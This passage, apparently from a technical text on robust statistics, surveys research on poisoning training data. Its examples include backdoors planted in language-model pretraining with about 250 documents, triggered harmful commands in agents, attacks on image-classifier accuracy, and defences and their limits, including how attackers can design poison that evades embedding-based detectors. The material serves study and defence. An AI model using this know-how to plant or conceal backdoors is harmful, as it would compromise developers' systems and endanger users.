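A poisoner may want to lower a model's overall accuracy, change its answers to a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues attacked the overall accuracy of an image classifier (*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, 2025). Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues studied backdoors in image classifiers (*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, 2023). Souly, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors in language models during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).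 Hu, Hu and colleagues did the same to agents that run commands on a computer (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026).

| Attack | Goal | Budget | Access | Knowledge | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong contamination, for comparison | Move an estimate | A share ε of the records | Replace any records | The whole sample and the method | Distance from the true value |
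| Overall accuracy (Engstrom and colleagues) | More errors on ordinary inputs | 2.5% of the training images | Replace images and labels | The training images and method, but not the test images | Accuracy on new, ordinary images |
| Chosen inputs | Wrong answers to particular inputs | Often a few examples | Add, alter or relabel | The inputs in question | The answers to those inputs |
| Backdoor in an image classifier (Khaddaj and colleagues) | A chosen label whenever the trigger appears | A small share, such as 1% | Alter images and labels | The clean training set | Effect of the trigger, with normal accuracy unchanged |
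| Backdoor in a language model (Souly and colleagues) | Gibberish after the trigger | 100, 250 or 500 documents | Add documents | None of the clean data needed | How garbled the text is with and without the trigger |
| Backdoor in an agent (Hu and colleagues) | A harmful command after the trigger | At most 0.1% of the training text | Add documents | Neither the model, the clean data nor the later training | The command in at least one of 32 attempts |

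An attacker who posts web pages in the hope that a developer will collect them is much weaker than a strong contaminator. They can't delete honest documents or read the finished data set, and they don't know how the developer will train the model. They may still control a good deal of text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training corpus. Outside contractors who write examples for later training may have more direct access, but researchers have studied this route less.

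However, the poisoner's goal is often easier to achieve. To shift an average, false records have to outweigh many honest ones. A backdoor affects inputs that are rare in the honest data, so there may be no honest records to outweigh. The poisoner also wants the model's normal behaviour to stay the same, because a visible drop in quality could reveal the attack.

### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the adversary controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. In a large model's corpus of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They asked whether a fixed number of documents might be enough to poison a model.

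The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 false documents at random through each set. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

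The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

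In further experiments, the researchers varied one factor at a time. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many false examples the model had been trained on, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Putting many false examples in the same training step made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

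The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of false examples needed. The increase is only about three according to a formula the researchers fitted to these results, though they warn that small changes in the data can lead to a different formula.

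The number of false examples needed stays "near-constant" as clean data is added, but other factors affect it more. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo with smaller adjustments at each step raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In fine-tuning, false examples also worked best when spread evenly through the training data and were mostly ineffective when they all came at the beginning. The order of the records does not affect a mean or median.

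Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their backdoors. Examples chosen to correct the planted behaviour worked much faster, and about 100 of them cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a developer usually wouldn't. The 250-document result therefore shows how easily a model can acquire a backdoor, but not whether it would survive in a finished product.

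Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with false documents making up 0.1% of the text. They then trained the models to act as agents, using only clean data. They counted the backdoor as working on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the backdoor worked on 13%, 52% and 93% of prompts, in order of model size. When the trigger was a rare string planted in material the agent reads, it worked on 2%, 4% and 10.5%.

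When Hu and colleagues cut the false text to 2,500 documents, the attack's success fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4% in single runs of the largest model with the rare string. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Similar amounts of false text thus produced a reliable backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study but a barely measurable one in Hu and colleagues'. The behaviour Hu and colleagues planted was more complex and had to survive much more clean training, but comparing the two studies can't show how much each difference contributed. Hu and colleagues also kept the amount of clean text fixed, so their work doesn't test whether the number of false documents needed stays constant as that amount grows.

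Their finding about model size may help explain the constancy. If larger models learn a backdoor more readily from the same data, this could offset the dilution from the extra clean text they usually train on. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

### Why such a small share can be enough

Harm is measured over different inputs here than in the earlier sections, which is why these results seem to contradict the earlier finding that the harm an adversary can do shrinks with ε. For example, if 0.00016% of the readings in data set B were false, the median would be off by less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

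Suppose an operator collects 150 million response-time readings and publishes a separate median for each customer. An adversary who adds 250 false readings can't noticeably move the overall median. But if they assign all 250 to a customer with no genuine readings, ε is 100% for that customer's records, and the adversary can set that customer's median to any value.

A trigger singles out a group of training examples in the same way. If every false example contains the trigger, and a share p of the honest examples contains it too, then the false share among examples with the trigger is

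ε / (ε + (1 − ε)p)

Suppose a corpus of 150 million documents includes 250 false ones, all containing the trigger. If 15 honest documents also contain the trigger, 94% of the documents with the trigger are false. If 15,000 honest documents contain it, 1.6% are. The false documents lose their majority once p, the fraction of honest documents that contain the trigger, exceeds roughly ε, the fraction of the corpus that is false. A common phrase is therefore much harder to hijack than a rare one.

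The formula also suggests why extra clean data may not help. Adding clean documents without the trigger lowers ε for the whole corpus but doesn't change the false share among documents with the trigger. But the formula doesn't explain why the model needed more than 100 poisoned documents. A single false reading would change a table of medians, whereas a language model learns from all its other text how to continue after an unfamiliar phrase, and overriding that takes repeated examples.

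A guarantee about average error doesn't rule out a backdoor. If one honest input in ten million contains the trigger, a model that fails on every such input loses only 0.00001 percentage points of accuracy on honest inputs. But an adversary can add the trigger to an input at will. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because their inputs almost never contain the trigger. A model with one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard benchmarks. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

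Random subsampling could weaken a backdoor directly, whereas in estimation it helps only by breaking up the adversary's coordination. If a backdoor depends on the number of false documents, training on a random 40% of the corpus would leave about 100 of the 250, which might be too few to work. But the developer would lose 60% of the honest text, and the adversary could restore the attack by planting 625 documents.

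### Attacks on overall accuracy

An adversary who wants to make a model worse at everything is much closer to the adversary in robust statistics. Engstrom and colleagues say that their setting resembles Huber contamination and is strictly harder for the attacker than planting a backdoor. Their adversary sees the honest images before writing the false ones but doesn't choose which images to replace. This is close to the adaptive form of adding records described earlier.

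Engstrom and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, using 40,000 training images. They replaced 1,000 of these (2.5%) with false images. The attack calculates how changes to the false images would affect the trained model's errors, then adjusts the images step by step to increase those errors. This lowered accuracy on new images from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack, under the same restrictions, lowered it by less than one percentage point. Part of the effect depended on a training procedure they had modified to suit their method. With a standard procedure, the same false images lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

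Even the smaller drop is about four times the share of false images, whereas false test results can change a pass rate by at most their own share. Training can magnify the harm because the model applies what it learned from a false example to many other inputs. But the attack needed a substantial share of the data, thousands of times larger than the share of text that was enough to plant a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter language model.

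Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how a language model's performance on clean text worsens as ε grows. They first worked out what should happen if everything varies smoothly. For a model with a single parameter, let H be the curvature of the clean loss at its lowest point, and let g be the strength with which false examples pull the parameter away from there. Training on the mixture then moves the parameter by about εg/H. Since the loss curve is flat at its lowest point, this small shift raises the clean loss by only about

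ε²g² / (2H)

Cutting ε by a factor of 10 would therefore cut the harm by a factor of 100. This fits the earlier results for normal data, where the unavoidable error in the mean is of order ε, so its square is of order ε².

The language models in their experiments did not follow this rule. The relative increase in perplexity grew roughly as a non-integer power of ε, and that power changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues prove that the smooth case generally gives a power of exactly 2, so something less regular must be involved. They suggest heavy tails, where rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A method that limits the influence of extreme examples to keep out poison would then also lose some of that information.

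Halder and colleagues solved this trade-off exactly for a simplified form of regression in which the chance of a value above t falls as t^(−q). With ample data, the harm grows as ε^(2 − 2/q), which is the square of the limit given earlier for estimating a heavy-tailed mean. If the number of parameters instead grows in proportion to the number of examples, the harm grows as ε^(q/(q + 2)). For q = 3, reducing ε by a factor of 100 cuts the harm by a factor of about 460 in the first case and about 16 in the second. The link between this regression and real language models is a hypothesis, which they support with numerical evidence.

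### Searching for poisoned examples with the filter

The filter finds false records by looking for a direction with too much variance, and researchers soon applied the idea to training data. Bahng and Zhang describe a defence from 2018 called spectral signatures. The late layers of a neural network turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects what the image shows. If an adversary has labelled pictures of other things as dogs, the embeddings of those pictures may lie in a different direction from those of real dogs. The defence finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most and flags the examples that lie unusually far out along them.

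Sever builds on this idea by applying the filter to gradients, which describe how each example would change the model, so it targets the examples that pull training in an unusual direction. SPECTRE, a 2021 method that also builds on the idea, first robustly estimates how honest embeddings vary, so that large but harmless variation is less likely to hide the false examples.

Defences that search embeddings all depend on training to put honest and false examples in different places. Khaddaj and colleagues report that these defences work against a broad range of attacks, but that an attacker who knows about them can design false examples whose embeddings overlap with the honest ones. Bahng and Zhang describe the same weakness, which arises because the network computes the embeddings after learning from the poisoned data. The adversary can therefore influence the measurements that the defence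 relies on. They call defending against such attacks an open problem.

A filter that misses false records also does less harm in estimation than in training. In data set C, false records close enough to the honest ones to pass the filter could move the mean only slightly. But false training examples can be close to the honest ones on average and still create a backdoor by teaching the model to respond to a trigger.

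False examples are also hard to detect because they make up so little of a large corpus. If 250 of 150 million documents lie 100 standard deviations from the rest, all in the same direction, they raise the variance in that direction by less than 2%. Nobody knows the natural variance of text embeddings precisely enough to notice that. A detector that judges documents one at a time faces the problem of false alarms described earlier. If it wrongly flags one genuine document in a thousand, it will flag about 150,000 of them, along with at most 250 false ones. Even if the developer accepts losing those genuine documents and the detector catches 90% of the false ones, the adversary can compensate by planting 2,500 instead of 250.

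### Is it a backdoor or a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that treating poisoned examples as outliers is the wrong approach. Robust statistics relies on knowing something about the clean distribution, such as a limit on its variance, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs. They argue that without one, the trigger in the poisoned examples is just another feature of the data.

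"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" gives two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first adds hats to some of the cat pictures and leaves the labels alone. The trained model then tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when a hat was added. Every label in the altered data is correct, and a cat in a hat is a plausible picture, so it is hard to say what a detector should flag. The second example leaves the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make a model label it "tennis ball", although nobody had planted this behaviour.

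A defence has to assume something about the attack or the clean data, and an adversary can try to violate that assumption. Some defences look for small triggers, so they can miss a larger one such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean inputs, which an adversary can get around by labelling the examples correctly.

Pichler and colleagues prove a formal version of this limit. Their detector tests whether a data set contains backdoored examples, without information about how the adversary made them. They give it the exact clean distribution, which is far more than any real defender has, and they require backdoored examples to differ greatly from clean ones. If examples can take infinitely many values, then for every such detector there is a clean distribution and an attack against which it performs no better than chance.

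Suppose honest examples are spread evenly over a huge number of values, and the adversary draws false ones from a secret, randomly chosen 1% of those values. The total variation distance between honest and false examples is 0.99. But unless some value appears twice, a sample of false examples looks just like a sample of honest ones, though an analyst who knew the secret 1% could easily tell them apart.

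When the number of possible values is finite, the number of training examples needed for universal detection grows roughly as the square root of the number of possible values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits, and its square root has about 3,700. Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection is feasible only for very small tables of data. Their theorem covers the worst case, and they stress that detectors can still work against particular kinds of attack.

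Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To measure strength, let g(k) be the model's average score on examples with a given feature when exactly k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength at k is then

g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images a false label and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They also developed a cheaper approximation, and report that removing the examples with the strongest feature worked against a variety of standard attacks.

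One argument for assuming that a planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data is that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the weaker one. This is only partly convincing. A model needs to learn some features, such as what tennis balls look like, and deleting the pictures that contain them would make it worse. A planted trigger has no legitimate use, so a defender would want to remove it even if it were weaker.

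An adversary might also settle for a weak trigger. Hu and colleagues' rare string worked on about one prompt in ten, even with 32 attempts, but that could be enough for an adversary with many potential victims. A trigger's strength also depends on k. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents had no clear effect and 250 had a large one, so the trigger would look weak at small values of k, and a natural feature that a model learns from 20 examples could look stronger.

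A method that always removes the examples with the strongest feature would delete honest data when there was no attack, because clean data also has a strongest feature. Pichler and colleagues find that almost all studies of backdoor defences test them only on backdoored models and don't report how often they raise false alarms on clean ones. Since most models are probably clean, a developer needs the false alarm rate to decide whether a defence is worth using.

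### Splitting the data and voting

One kind of defence limits the effect of a given number of false examples without trying to find them. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' predictions for each input by vote. A false example can affect only the model trained on its part, just as it can affect only one group's mean in median of means.

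If an adversary can add r examples, at most r models change their votes. As with reversed votes on a leaderboard, the leading answer is safe if it is ahead by more than 2r votes. For example, if 600 of 1,000 models answer "cat" and 300 answer "dog", adding up to 149 examples cannot change the result. Replacing an example may affect two models, if the original and the false version belong to different parts of the training data.

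This certificate holds whatever the trigger looks like, and whether or not the input contains it. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a method of this type by Levine and Feizi, and point out that it assumes every important feature of the clean data appears in many training examples, because the models can agree only if they learn the same things from different parts of the data. In real data, many useful features appear in only a few examples. If a trigger that appears in 50 photographs doesn't affect the vote, a rare breed of dog that appears in 50 photographs will tend not to affect it either. As a result, Khaddaj and colleagues say, the method can certify predictions against only a limited number of false examples while keeping its accuracy competitive.

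Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data scales poorly to large language models. To withstand 250 added documents, the leading answer must be ahead by more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 models even if they all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves about 520 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the model it would replace. Withstanding Engstrom and colleagues' attack, which used 1,000 false images, would require dividing the 40,000 training images into more than 2,000 parts, each with fewer than 20 images.

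Voting also requires control over training. Many companies instead download a finished model, and Pichler and colleagues note that recent certified defences against poisoning don't apply to someone who receives a model without its training data.

Hu and colleagues think checking what an agent does is more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. An operator can limit the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment or require a person to approve risky commands. These checks don't depend on recognising the trigger, because the harmful command has to run to do damage. They are less useful if the harm is hard to see, as when a coding agent inserts a subtle flaw into a program. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command, and it is still unknown whether an adversary could plant this subtler behaviour as durably.
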